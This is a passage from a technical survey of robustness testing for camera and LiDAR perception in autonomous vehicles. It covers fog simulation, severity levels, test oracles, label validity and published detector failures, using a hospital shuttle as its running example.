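A better solution is to estimate distance with another neural network. Mohamed and Huang compared two such methods on road scenes. The first fills the gaps between LiDAR measurements and had a typical error of 1.9 m, while the second uses only the photograph and had an error of 3.9 m. They chose the second because the first placed parts of the sky 40 to 50 m away, which left the sky far too clear. The chosen network's distances were off by about 15% on average. Since β and *d* enter the equation only as a product, overestimating a pedestrian's distance by 15% affects her image as much as reducing visibility from 200 m to 174 m. A test that an engineer logs as "at the limit" may therefore be outside the domain for some of the people in the scene.

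Even perfect depth data can give the wrong distance for simulating fog. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) uses rendered scenes, for which every distance is available, and points out that the depth supplied with common datasets differs from the length of the line of sight. Depth usually means the distance straight ahead, but light travels along the slanted line to the object. For a pedestrian 45 degrees off to the side, that line is 41% longer.

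The equation also assumes that the fog has the same density everywhere and that the airlight is constant. Constant airlight is generally realistic only by day, because street lamps and headlights light up fog unevenly at night. *SynFog* (2024) adds that images made this way leave out the physics of the lens and the sensor. For example, real fog dims the light before the camera adds its noise. Adding fog to a finished photograph fades its noise along with the scene, so the result is less noisy than a real foggy photograph. *SynFog* avoids this by tracing light rays through simulated fog and then passing the result through a model of the camera, but this requires a complete 3D scene.

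### The same fog for LiDAR

A LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) derive the power of the returning pulse in fog:

power in fog = power in clear air × exp(−2αR)

Here *R* is the distance to the object and α is the attenuation coefficient for laser light. If α equals β for visible light, the fraction that survives is *t*². The table uses the 2% convention for the shuttle's 200 m limit and for fog with 90 m visibility, which is outside the shuttle's domain.

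| Distance | Camera contrast, 200 m | LiDAR power, 200 m | Camera contrast, 90 m | LiDAR power, 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 68% | 65% | 42% |
| 20 m | 68% | 46% | 42% | 18% |
| 50 m | 38% | 14% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 100 m | 14% | 2% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

The sensor loses a return when the return's power drops below the minimum the receiver can detect. Suppose the return from a pedestrian at 50 m has five times that minimum power in clear air. In fog with 200 m visibility, it would have 0.7 times the minimum, so the sensor would miss her. If her clothes reflected twice as much light, the return would have 1.4 times the minimum and the sensor would still detect her.

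Fog also adds false returns because its droplets reflect light. When their echo is stronger than the object's, the LiDAR records a point in mid-air in front of the object. Hahner and colleagues saw many such points in real fog where the road bordered open space, and few where a nearby hill returned a strong echo. Their simulation reproduces this pattern. Mohamed and Huang use the same method and set the camera fog and the LiDAR fog from one visibility figure. Degrading each sensor separately could simulate thick fog for one and a clear day for the other.

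### Is "level 3" inside the domain?

The shuttle's domain ends at 200 m visibility. A tester who has run "fog, level 3" can't tell from the label whether that was inside the domain, because the 3 only means that this fog is thicker than level 2 in the same software. To place it, the tester needs to know how much contrast survives at a known distance, and can then solve the fog equation for visibility:

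V = 3.912 × d / (−ln t)

If level 3 leaves 38% of the contrast at 50 m, visibility is 200 m, which is the domain's limit. But if the software applies the same fog to the whole image, regardless of distance, people at 10 m and 100 m also keep 38% of their contrast. That contrast corresponds to a visibility of 40 m for the first person and 400 m for the second, so the image is far outside the domain for one pedestrian and inside it for the other. No single visibility figure describes such an image, so nobody can convert ImageNet-C's fog levels this way.

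In *AegisBench*, a test of person detectors for search-and-rescue drones, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) give enough information to convert smoke severity roughly into visibility. Smoke at severity 3 lets through a quarter of the light on average, which corresponds to a visibility of about 141 m if the light travels 50 m through the smoke and about 281 m if it travels 100 m. They also give their low-light levels as exposure losses, the largest of which leaves about a twentieth of the light. They don't claim that any level matches a particular disaster.

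Verbal labels describe a perturbation's strength no better than numbered levels do. In the construction-site dataset, "heavy" fog means a visibility of 300 to 500 m, which is well inside the shuttle's domain. Mohamed and Huang describe anything above 300 m as mild haze.

Other perturbations need their own conversions. At severity 3, AegisBench applies a motion blur 16 pixels long to its smaller images. If the shuttle's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure time of 10 milliseconds, a person walking across its view 10 m ahead at 1.5 m per second moves 1.5 cm during the exposure, which blurs her by 1.5 pixels. She would have to cross at 58 km/h to be blurred by 16 pixels, though a sharp jolt to the camera could also cause that much blur.

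Physical units show where a test lies, but they don't make different perturbations equally hard. AegisBench's smoke and dust reduce contrast by nearly the same amount at severity 3, yet on one of the datasets a detector found 39% of the people in smoke and 6% in dust. To compare corruption types, testers often match them by how similar the degraded image is to the original. Kar and colleagues matched their levels to ImageNet-C's this way. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) did the same for simulated sensor faults before testing any model, which at least prevents anyone from choosing levels that favor a particular model. Even after this matching, the faults at level 5 were often harsher than natural corruptions at the same level.

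Five fixed severity levels can also skip much of the range of possible degradation. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much visual information each corrupted image had lost, from none to all of it. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they studied, the five levels covered between 33% (motion blur) and 59% (brightness) of this range. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images included almost no mildly degraded ones. One model beat another on these images but did worse than it when the test covered more of the range.

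The engineers can use the shuttle's operational domain to choose how strong the fog should be. They could test at visibilities of 1,000, 500, 300, 250 and 200 m, with smaller steps near the domain's limit because recall may fall quickly there. If they want a margin down to 150 m, they should test that too, and perhaps 90 m to see how the detector fails. They could then report the visibility at which recall drops below 0.85. If that is 240 m, the detector fails inside its domain, which the average recall over the five levels might not show.

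### PerturbationDrive

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, March 2026) is an open-source tool that provides ready-made perturbations for testing driver assistance systems. It can degrade stored images, or intercept a driving simulator's camera frames and degrade them while the system drives. Its 38 static perturbations, which change one frame at a time, fall into eight categories.

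| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, JPEG artefacts |
| Blur and focus | Defocus, motion blur |
| Weather | Fog, snow, frosted glass |
| Distortion | Elastic deformation, pixelation |
| Affine transformation | Rotation, scaling, reflection |
| Graphic pattern | Splatter, zigzag lines |
| Colour and tone | False colours, greyscale |
| Generative | Image translation with CycleGAN, artistic style transfer |

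PerturbationDrive also has dynamic perturbations, which continue from one frame to the next. It overlays video clips of rain, snow, smoke, glare or birds, and can simulate drops that land on the lens and slide down it. The continuity matters because raindrops drawn at random in each frame would flicker, and a system that compares frames might react to the flicker instead of the rain. A third group, the attention-guided perturbations, changes only the parts of the image that influence the model most or, for comparison, least.

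Leonhard and colleagues set the strength of the static perturbations by eye. Three assessors independently increased each one until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The maximum lies just below that point, and five equal steps cover the range up to it. Dynamic perturbations run from 20% to 100% opacity. Static level 3 is therefore in the middle of the range a human driver could manage, which makes it useful for comparing a system with a driver. But people can drive slowly in fog with 120 m visibility, so a level they can handle may still be outside the shuttle's operational domain.

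In the simulator, the tool can raise the level of a perturbation until the car crashes or leaves its lane. It can also search for damaging combinations of road shape, perturbation type and level.

### Searching for the most damaging change

The search in PerturbationDrive picks from a fixed list of perturbations. Other searches design the change itself, but they often do so for a single image, and the result may work only because of some accident of that image. A robot's camera delivers a stream of different images. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, from October 2026, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) therefore looked for one change that works across many scenes. They tested a small wheeled robot whose neural network steers it around a taped track. Their method has three steps:

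1. Group 16,048 camera images by what they show and how the robot was moving, then take one image from each of the 51 groups.
2. For each of these images, calculate how much each pixel influences the steering, and add up the results to make one map.
3. Place small circles of noise at the same positions in all 51 images. Repeatedly add, remove, move or resize a circle, with a preference for influential areas, and keep the patterns that offer the best trade-offs between a large average change in steering and few altered pixels.

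A pattern has at most ten circles and covers less than 10% of the image. In the median run, 70% of the patterns that the search kept made the simulated robot leave the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search with the same number of attempts. The figure was 50% when Sohail and colleagues optimised for one image at a time, and 57.5% when they used all 51 images but no map. The difference between 50% and 57.5% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for the map is stronger than the evidence for using many scenes.

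These percentages describe patterns that a search selected because they harm perception, so they are not failure rates in operation. No one can say whether the patterns fall inside or outside an operational domain until someone finds a physical cause for them, such as dirt on the lens.

Sohail and colleagues also tested the real robot with 60 patterns, half of which had caused failures in simulation. The robot left the course with 43 of them. They had run each pattern twice in simulation. For 58 of the 61 simulated runs that failed, the real robot failed with the same pattern. It also failed for 28 of the 59 simulated runs that ended safely, perhaps partly because the real track had tighter bends.

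## What counts as a correct answer on a perturbed input?

Every test needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether the output is right. For an ordinary photograph from the shuttle, the oracle compares the output with boxes that people have drawn around the pedestrians. Testers usually reuse those boxes after degrading the photograph, assuming that the right answer hasn't changed.

A perturbation can change the correct answer. If a tester mirrors the image, every box has to move to the other side. Fog can even leave an image with no right answer. If the pedestrian in the dark coat and the pale wall behind her are both 100 m away in simulated fog with 50 m visibility, the difference in brightness between coat and wall falls from 0.50 to 0.0002. An ordinary image file has only 256 brightness levels, so the two nearly always round to the same value. The picture with her is practically identical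 to the picture without her, and no detector can be right about both. If the tester keeps the original box, missing her still counts as a false negative. At 10 m in the same fog she keeps 46% of her contrast, so a person could easily see her, and a miss is the detector's failure.

### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing replaces the drawn boxes with a rule for how the outputs for an original and a changed input should be related. The tester counts any violation of the rule as a failure. For instance, *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) suggests that a recognition system should find the same objects in a video whether it runs forwards or backwards. The shuttle's detector should return mirrored boxes for a mirrored image and the same boxes when a little rain is added. This approach is appealing where labels are scarce, as they are for the underwater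 robots in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026).

Relations that must hold exactly cause false alarms, so testers need a tolerance. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) inserts objects into recorded scenes and tests whether the other detections stay the same, but their bounding boxes drift slightly even when nothing has gone wrong.

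The classic example comes from steering. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three neural networks that had come second, third and sixth in a public competition to steer a car from camera images. They altered brightness, contrast, sharpness and geometry, and added rain and fog. Ideally the steering angle would stay the same, but a car can safely take slightly different angles on the same road. They settled on this rule:

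(human label − output on changed image)² ≤ λ × mean squared error on original images

A small λ flags harmless deviations, and a large one lets real errors through. Although Tian and colleagues call this a metamorphic relation, it compares the network with a human label and not with its own earlier output, so it needs labels after all. The number of errors they report depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple changes | Rain | Fog |
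|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 removes 99% of the rain errors but only 69% of the fog errors, so the evidence of a problem is much stronger for fog than for rain. At λ = 5, though, one network accounts for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog errors.

The rule also allows the largest deviations for the least accurate network. The outputs run from −1 to 1, where 1 means 25 degrees, and the three networks had mean squared errors of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10. If those errors are on the same scale, λ = 5 allows deviations of up to 12.5, 13.7 and 17.7 degrees.

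Tian and colleagues checked the 6,339 errors reported at λ = 5 by hand and judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms. For the simple changes, the share of false alarms was 8%. They checked only reported errors, so the number of real errors that fell within the tolerance is unknown.

Some changes alter the right answer too much for any tolerance to cover. For example, rotating the image by 30 degrees may call for a different steering angle. For the simple changes, Tian and colleagues therefore kept only settings where a network's mean squared error stayed close to its error on the original images (within 0.03 in the table above). This filter removes unfair tests, but it can also remove fair ones. If a moderate blur caused large steering errors on every image, the mean error would rise and the filter would discard the blur, even though the right answer had not changed.

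### Retention is not recall

Without labels, a tester can only compare a detector's output on the perturbed image with its output on the original. The natural score is retention, the share of the original detections that the detector still makes after the perturbation. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) separates two requirements: prediction-preservation, which compares the two outputs with each other, and correctness-preservation, which compares accuracy against the true labels before and after the change.

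Suppose three detectors each look at 1,000 pedestrians, first in clear images and then in the same images with added fog.

| Detector | Found when clear | Found in both | Found only in fog | Retention | Recall in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 800 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| B | 800 | 700 | 100 | 87.5% | 80% |
| C | 980 | 882 | 0 | 90% | 88.2% |

Detector A keeps every detection in fog but still misses a fifth of the pedestrians. Detector C loses a tenth of its detections but finds 82 more people in fog than A. Detector B has the same recall as A but finds a partly different set of people in fog, which would matter to any software that tracks pedestrians from frame to frame.

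Retention does limit what recall can be, if the recall on clear images is known:

retention × clear recall ≤ recall in fog ≤ retention × clear recall + (1 − clear recall)

For detector C, this puts recall in fog between 88.2% and 90.2%, so retention is nearly as informative as new labels. For detector A, the range is 80% to 100%. Retention is therefore a reasonable substitute for recall only when the detector is good on clear images.

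Another weakness of retention on unlabelled images is that it includes false positives. A mistaken box around a lamp post raises retention if it survives the fog. If the fog removes the box, this counts as a failure even though the output has improved.

Correctness-preservation doesn't guarantee good performance either. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the classifier ResNet-50 recognises the car in one of three photographs. On six versions with altered brightness, it recognises the car in two. It meets the requirement because its accuracy is still one in three. Its predictions stay the same on five of the six versions, but they stayed the same on all three of the least altered images, so it fails prediction-preservation.

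The two scores can also rank models differently. Shen and colleagues found that one network was more accurate than another under Gaussian noise but less consistent with its own earlier answers. Recent work still mixes the terms. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes a robustness test as checking that outputs remain stable, but its robustness score is the share of correct answers against the true labels. Detector A would get 80% on that kind of score and 100% on a stability score.

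### Does the label survive?

Reusing the original labels is safe only if they are still correct after the perturbation, and the direct way to check is to ask people. Riccio and Tonella (2022) did this in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* for five programs that alter or synthesise images until a classifier gives an unexpected answer. They call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. A valid image can look unrealistic, and it may no longer show what the original showed.

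Riccio and Tonella generated 100 images per program for handwritten digits, 100 per program for photographed house numbers, and 20 per program for ImageNet, which one program could not handle. All the digits started as a 5. Two assessors from a pool of 220 judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity.

On average, human assessors accepted 96% of the handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers as valid, but only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. Sinvad, which uses a generative model, did especially badly. The assessors agreed on 74 of its house numbers and accepted 67, of which only about six still showed the original 5. The test had counted all these images as classifier errors, even those that had become a valid 1.

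These validity figures are probably too high. The assessors disagreed on about a quarter of the house numbers, and those were presumably the hardest to recognise. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) handles this better by letting people answer "unsure" and reporting how often they do. The ImageNet images in Riccio and Tonella's study also all started as pictures of pizza, which may be an easy case. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) found that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, preserved more than 86% of labels for pizza but only about half for teddy bears.

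Software can do some of this checking. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that compress and rebuild each image, then reject the image if the rebuilt version is poor. The validators accepted 84% of the images, and their decisions matched human judgements 78% of the time. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including patchworks in which people saw no real object. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine several measures of image similarity with human judgements on selected images, and report an average accuracy at least 12.9% better than their baselines.

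Even a few invalid inputs can distort the list of failures, and they make up a larger share of it as detectors improve. Suppose fog completely hides 20 of 1,000 pedestrians. A detector that misses a fifth of the other 980 has 216 misses in total, 9% of which are unavoidable. A detector that misses only 2% of the other 980 has about 40 misses, half of which are unavoidable.

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference of this kind for photographs altered by a generative model. People found that 299 of 300 random images had kept their label, but accepted only 82.7% of a sample that a classifier had got wrong. It is plausible that misclassified images are invalid more often, but the two figures are inconsistent. The classifier was wrong on 53% of all the altered images. If 17% of those were invalid, then at least 9% of all the images were, or about 28 in a random 300, whereas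 people found only one. Baresi and colleagues asked two types of question, which may explain the gap. In their driving scenes, people agreed on a verdict for only 13 images with pedestrians, and in 11 of these the pedestrians were still present after the alteration.

False alarms can be much more common than the 2% in *DeepTest*. For language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that only 62% of 967 violations checked by hand were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input.

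### Limits based on human sight

To avoid judging every test image by hand, Hu and colleagues measured how much degradation people tolerate and used that as the limit for tests. Their principle is that if a change doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's either.

Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 participants images for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained a car. They tested eight types of change, using 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each type, and five people judged each image. They measured the strength of a change as the share of visual information lost. For each type, they set the limit where human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals. The limit was 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random changes of colour.

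None of 13 image classifiers met the resulting requirements with 95% confidence. A classifier can fail by a small margin, because the requirement for correctness allows no loss of accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 failed with an accuracy of 99.08%, against 99.53% on the original images.

The shuttle's engineers couldn't simply adopt these limits. The limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84 on CIFAR-10, another dataset, whose pictures are small and blurry, and Hu and colleagues warn that the limits don't transfer between kinds of images. The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, since with more participants a smaller drop in accuracy would be statistically significant. Finally, the measure covers the whole picture, but fog can erase a distant pedestrian while leaving most of the visual information in the foreground intact.

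### Separating safe from unsafe changes by calculation

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, try to do without human judgements of each change. They treat an image as a point with one coordinate per pixel value. From that point, the straight line to any image of another class is an unsafe direction, because moving far enough along it changes the right answer. They choose 50 example images from every other class, which for ImageNet gives 49,950 unsafe directions. The score of a perturbation is the largest value, over all these examples, of

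2 × distance moved towards the example / total distance to the example

A score of 1 therefore means the perturbation has moved the image halfway towards a picture of something else. Random noise can change every pixel a lot and still score low, because it hardly moves the image towards any particular picture.

In one demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same maximum change to a pixel. Higher colour saturation scored 0.38, noise 0.82 and motion blur 1.30, while a change that turned the picture into another class scored 3.16. The order is sensible, but the cut-off of 1 that they use elsewhere would class the motion blur as unsafe, although the blurred picture still shows a rose hip. They concede that their threshold is coarse.

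They also scored 30 types of corruption at five severities on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Severe weather effects scored high, which they attribute to the loss of most of the signal. These high scores are a reason to check severe fog images before counting failures on them, but they don't prove that a person can no longer recognise the object. A plain grey picture lies roughly between any two unrelated photographs, so fog moves an image partway towards many other classes at once without making it look like any of them.

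For a pedestrian detector, the more useful version of the measure counts only changes to the object's pixels. In one example, a change to the background alone scored 1.4 on the ordinary measure and 0 on this one, while a change to the object alone scored 0.68 and 1.78.

### Is human sight the right standard?

Limiting a test to images that people can recognise makes it fair to a camera-based detector, but machines can sometimes do better than people. Shen and colleagues compared 21 networks with 7,718 people on 14 types of image corruption. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range of severity. Under Gaussian noise, however, the best three networks were more accurate than people once more than 85% of the visual information was gone. Discarding every image that people can't recognise would hide this advantage.

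Human sight is an even worse guide for LiDAR. A LiDAR emits its own light, so it can detect someone in dark clothes on an unlit path whom a person would miss. In fog it can do worse than a person, because its light must cross the fog twice. A limit based on human sight would be too lenient for LiDAR at night and might be impossible to meet in fog.

Human sight doesn't determine what safety requires either. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) considers, among other measures, the distance at which drivers detect an obstacle. This is more practical because it can be compared with the distance needed to stop. At 20 km/h, with a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the shuttle stops in about 10.5 m, so it doesn't have to detect everyone a person can see 100 m away. But it travels 11 m in two seconds, and if a low sun would blind a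 human driver for that long, the safety case may well require the shuttle to detect a pedestrian the driver would miss.

The engineers can allow for this by keeping every pedestrian's label and recording separately whether a human viewer can still see that pedestrian. Suppose viewers can recognise 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in a set of foggy images, and the detector finds 855 of those and 5 of the other 100. Its recall is 95% for visible pedestrians and 86% for all pedestrians. The 95% is the fairer measure of the detector, but the shuttle's safety case has to use the 86%, because the 95 pedestrians missed by both the viewers and the detector are still on the road.

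## What have tests inside the domain found?

Researchers have repeatedly made good detectors miss people and objects that a human can still see, by adding haze, blur or snow. Few experiments give visibility in metres or rain in millimetres per hour, so it is hard to tell whether the conditions lie inside a particular operational domain. "Inside the domain" often means only that a vehicle could plausibly meet these conditions in ordinary service.

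### Person detectors in haze and blur

In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues tested several of the leading person detectors of the time. They altered images with standard pixel operations, and for haze and defocus they also made versions that depend on distance, which they took from stereo images (pairs of photographs from two cameras side by side). With both kinds, some barely perceptible changes caused a catastrophic drop in performance. In some cases they could predict the effect of the distance-based versions without distance data, which helps testers who have only ordinary photographs.

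Their most striking examples use a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed confidence threshold. For each person in an image, it takes the highest threshold at which the detector still reports that person and counts the false positives per image at that threshold. *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), a blog post by co-author Philip Koopman, shows images in which moderate blur and haze raised this number by three to five orders of magnitude for the MS-CNN detector.

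Suppose the shuttle's camera takes ten images per second, and a threshold low enough to detect a certain pedestrian produces one false positive per 10,000 images, or about one every 17 minutes. If the false positive rate needed to detect her rises by three orders of magnitude, the detector produces one false positive per second. If it rises by five, the detector produces 100 per second. Nobody could run a shuttle at that threshold, so in practice the detector misses her. But the post shows the images with the largest changes, so they are evidence of how badly a detector can fail, not how often it does.

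*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reported that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, failed to recognise objects in images with added snow, although people could still see them clearly. It also stated that training a model on several kinds of distortion does not make it robust to other kinds.

### Raising the weather until detection fails

Instead of testing at a few fixed severity levels, Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, search for the point at which detection first fails. They took 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. With Automold, a software library that adds weather to road images, they applied seven conditions at strengths from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%. For each photograph, condition and detector, the method has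 three steps:

1. Run the detector on the original and record its best detection.
2. Raise the strength until the class of that detection changes, or until its box no longer overlaps the original box closely enough.
3. Record this strength as the photograph's first failure coefficient.

The average over all photographs is the average first failure coefficient, or AFFC. A higher value means that the detector withstands more of the condition. Averaged over the seven conditions, Faster R-CNN reached 71.9%, YOLOv11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and Detectron2 39.6%. (YOLO is a family of fast detectors. Detectron2 is a software library that contains several detectors, so its score is hard to attribute to one design.)

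The average hides large differences between conditions:

| Condition | YOLOv5s | YOLOv11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |

Faster R-CNN scored 70% in fog and 98.8% in darkness, and no amount of added brightness made it fail.

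Some of the low values probably come more from the method than from the detectors. Pettersen and Zhu record only the best detection in each image. If a photograph shows two cars and extra brightness gives the second car the higher score, the method counts a failure even if the detector still finds both. That could explain why average confidence hardly changed with brightness or shadow, while the YOLO models "failed" at strengths of 20 to 25%. The method also compares a detector's output with its own earlier output, so it measures retention rather than recall.

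Another reason to doubt the snow values is that the weather software may have distorted them. All the models lost confidence sharply between 0 and 2.5% snow, then gradually regained it as the snow increased. In rain, their confidence dropped suddenly at about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute these drops to the software because they occurred in all the models at once.

The recovery in snow also shows why testers have to try every step. If a detector that fails at 30% always failed at 40% too, they could halve the range repeatedly and find the first failure in about six runs instead of up to 40. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of four detectors fell steadily with severity for most corruptions, but a detector can still fail on a single image, recover and fail again as severity rises.

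In a second experiment, Pettersen and Zhu tested a racing team's detectors for the cones that mark a track. Extra training on synthetic bad weather and lighting raised the overall AFFC from 83.9% to 89.6%, and the value for sun flare from 65% to 92.5%. In snow, however, the best retrained version scored 69.7%, below the original's 72.4%. Two more rounds of training did not improve the overall AFFC further.

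### From a failure curve to a domain limit

Pettersen and Zhu suggest using these values as safety limits, and write that Faster R-CNN can be expected to fail above 70% fog. But an average is a poor limit because a detector fails on many images at lower fog levels. For Detectron2 in fog, the standard deviation between images was 25.1 percentage points. If a detector had that standard deviation and an average failure point of 70%, and the values roughly followed a bell curve, it would fail on about one image in six before fog reached 45%. Keeping failures to one image in twenty would require a limit of about 29%. Pettersen and Zhu also note that the average may need to be combined with the standard deviation.

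It is better to plot the share of images on which the detector has not yet failed at each perturbation strength, or its recall if labels are available, and find where the curve crosses the required value. The strength also needs a physical unit, as Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge. The name of a perturbation can be ambiguous too. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) shows that "Gaussian blur" is a different operation in two programs by applying both versions to the same photograph.

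Suppose the shuttle's detector has a recall of 0.90 at 300 m visibility, 0.85 at 240 m and 0.40 at 200 m, and the requirement is 0.85. The maker can improve the detector or raise the domain's minimum visibility from 200 m to 240 m. Raising the minimum is legitimate, but it has an obvious drawback, since the shuttle now stays parked on mornings when it used to run.

The reasoning is circular if the maker uses a test to set the limit of the domain and then presents the same test as proof that the detector works throughout that domain. The maker put the limit where the detector passed, so the test could not have come out otherwise. Luck can easily affect where the limit is set. Suppose the detector's true recall at 240 m visibility is 0.83 and the test includes 200 pedestrians at that visibility. The detector then has about a one in four chance of finding at least 170 of them and appearing to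 meet the requirement. If it does, it will pass every time the test is repeated on the same images, but it would fail about three times in four on 200 new pedestrians.

New photographs protect against this kind of luck, but not against errors in the simulated fog if the maker adds it with the same software. If that software makes the fog too thin, both the limit and its confirmation would be too generous. A convincing confirmation therefore needs new scenes and another source of fog, preferably real fog.

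### Five detectors and a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) base the failure point on the distance a car needs to stop. A simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, while five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) process the same camera images. At each distance, the researchers set any score for the sign below 0.20 to zero, then calculate the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. The group passes if its mean reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stays above 0.75.

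The standard deviation measures disagreement among the detectors. If three detectors give the sign a score of 0.9 and two miss it, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44. If all five miss it, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so low disagreement is reassuring only when the mean is high. Vassilev and colleagues saw cases where every detector missed the sign, in simulation and in a short trial with a real car, and they treat these as systemic failures.

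Their first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect of the weather settings. A second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction or altered signs. Many scenarios passed comfortably, but the published failures include these:

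| Scenario | Mean score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the mean reaches 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | About 0 | Below 13.55 m |
| Strong rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Strong rain by day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, same ambulance | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Extreme rain and cloud, fog, low sun, tree hides part of the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |
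| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Dense fog, low sun, same altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

In the night rain, the mean rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and then rose above 0.75. Software that brakes when it detects a stop sign might release the brakes during such a dip.

The first row is the most worrying for the shuttle, which drives around a hospital. Clear weather and a parked ambulance are both well inside its domain, and a pedestrian can stand behind an ambulance just as a sign can.

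Vassilev and colleagues propose using such failures to draw the boundary of the operational domain. They also describe several failed scenarios as "far outside" the defined domain, which is circular if they classified those scenarios as outside because the detector failed. The same reasoning would put the ambulance on a clear day outside the domain, and no detector could ever fail inside it.

### When conditions combine

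Two conditions that are harmless alone can be harmful together, because each uses up part of a safety margin. The brightness of the pedestrian in the dark coat differs from the wall's by 0.50 on a clear day and by 0.188 in fog at the shuttle's limit. Suppose the camera's noise is 0.02 and the detector needs a difference of at least five times the noise, or 0.10. A gloomy afternoon with a ninth of the light roughly triples the noise relative to the signal, because random variation in light grows only with the square root of the amount of light. The detector then needs a difference of about 0.30, which the pedestrian exceeds without fog but not with it.

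| Condition | Difference | Noise | Ratio | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and bright | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | Yes |
| Fog | 0.188 | 0.02 | 9.4 | Yes |
| Gloom | 0.50 | 0.06 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Fog and gloom | 0.188 | 0.06 | 3.1 | No |

All four conditions can lie inside the shuttle's domain. A tester who checks fog only on bright photographs and low light only in clear air would pass the detector on both and miss its failure when fog and low light occur together.

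The size of an interaction can be calculated by comparing the joint loss with the sum of the separate ones:

interaction = loss under both − (loss under the first + loss under the second)

If fog lowers recall by 0.05, gloom lowers it by 0.04 and the two together lower it by 0.38, the interaction is 0.38 − 0.09 = 0.29. The interaction can also be negative, because two conditions can cause some of the same pedestrians to be missed. It must be negative if each condition alone lowers recall by 0.60, because recall can't fall by more than 1.

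The published stop-sign cases are weaker evidence of interaction than they appear. The ambulance alone kept the mean score near zero at the stopping distance, so adding rain, fog and darkness could hardly lower it further. These conditions delayed reliable detection by only another metre or two. The altered sign is a better example, since its score fell from 0.40 in clear weather to 0.02 in dense fog with a low sun. But without the score of an unaltered sign in the same fog, an interaction can't be distinguished from the effect of the fog itself. The full grid of weather settings provides more direct evidence, since YOLOv8's scores varied most when the densest fog coincided with the lowest sun.

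Rain degrades the image and also means that a detector must find the sign from farther away, because the car needs more distance to stop. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 mph with a human driver needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. They still judge the rainy scenarios by the dry distance, so their test is lenient in rain.

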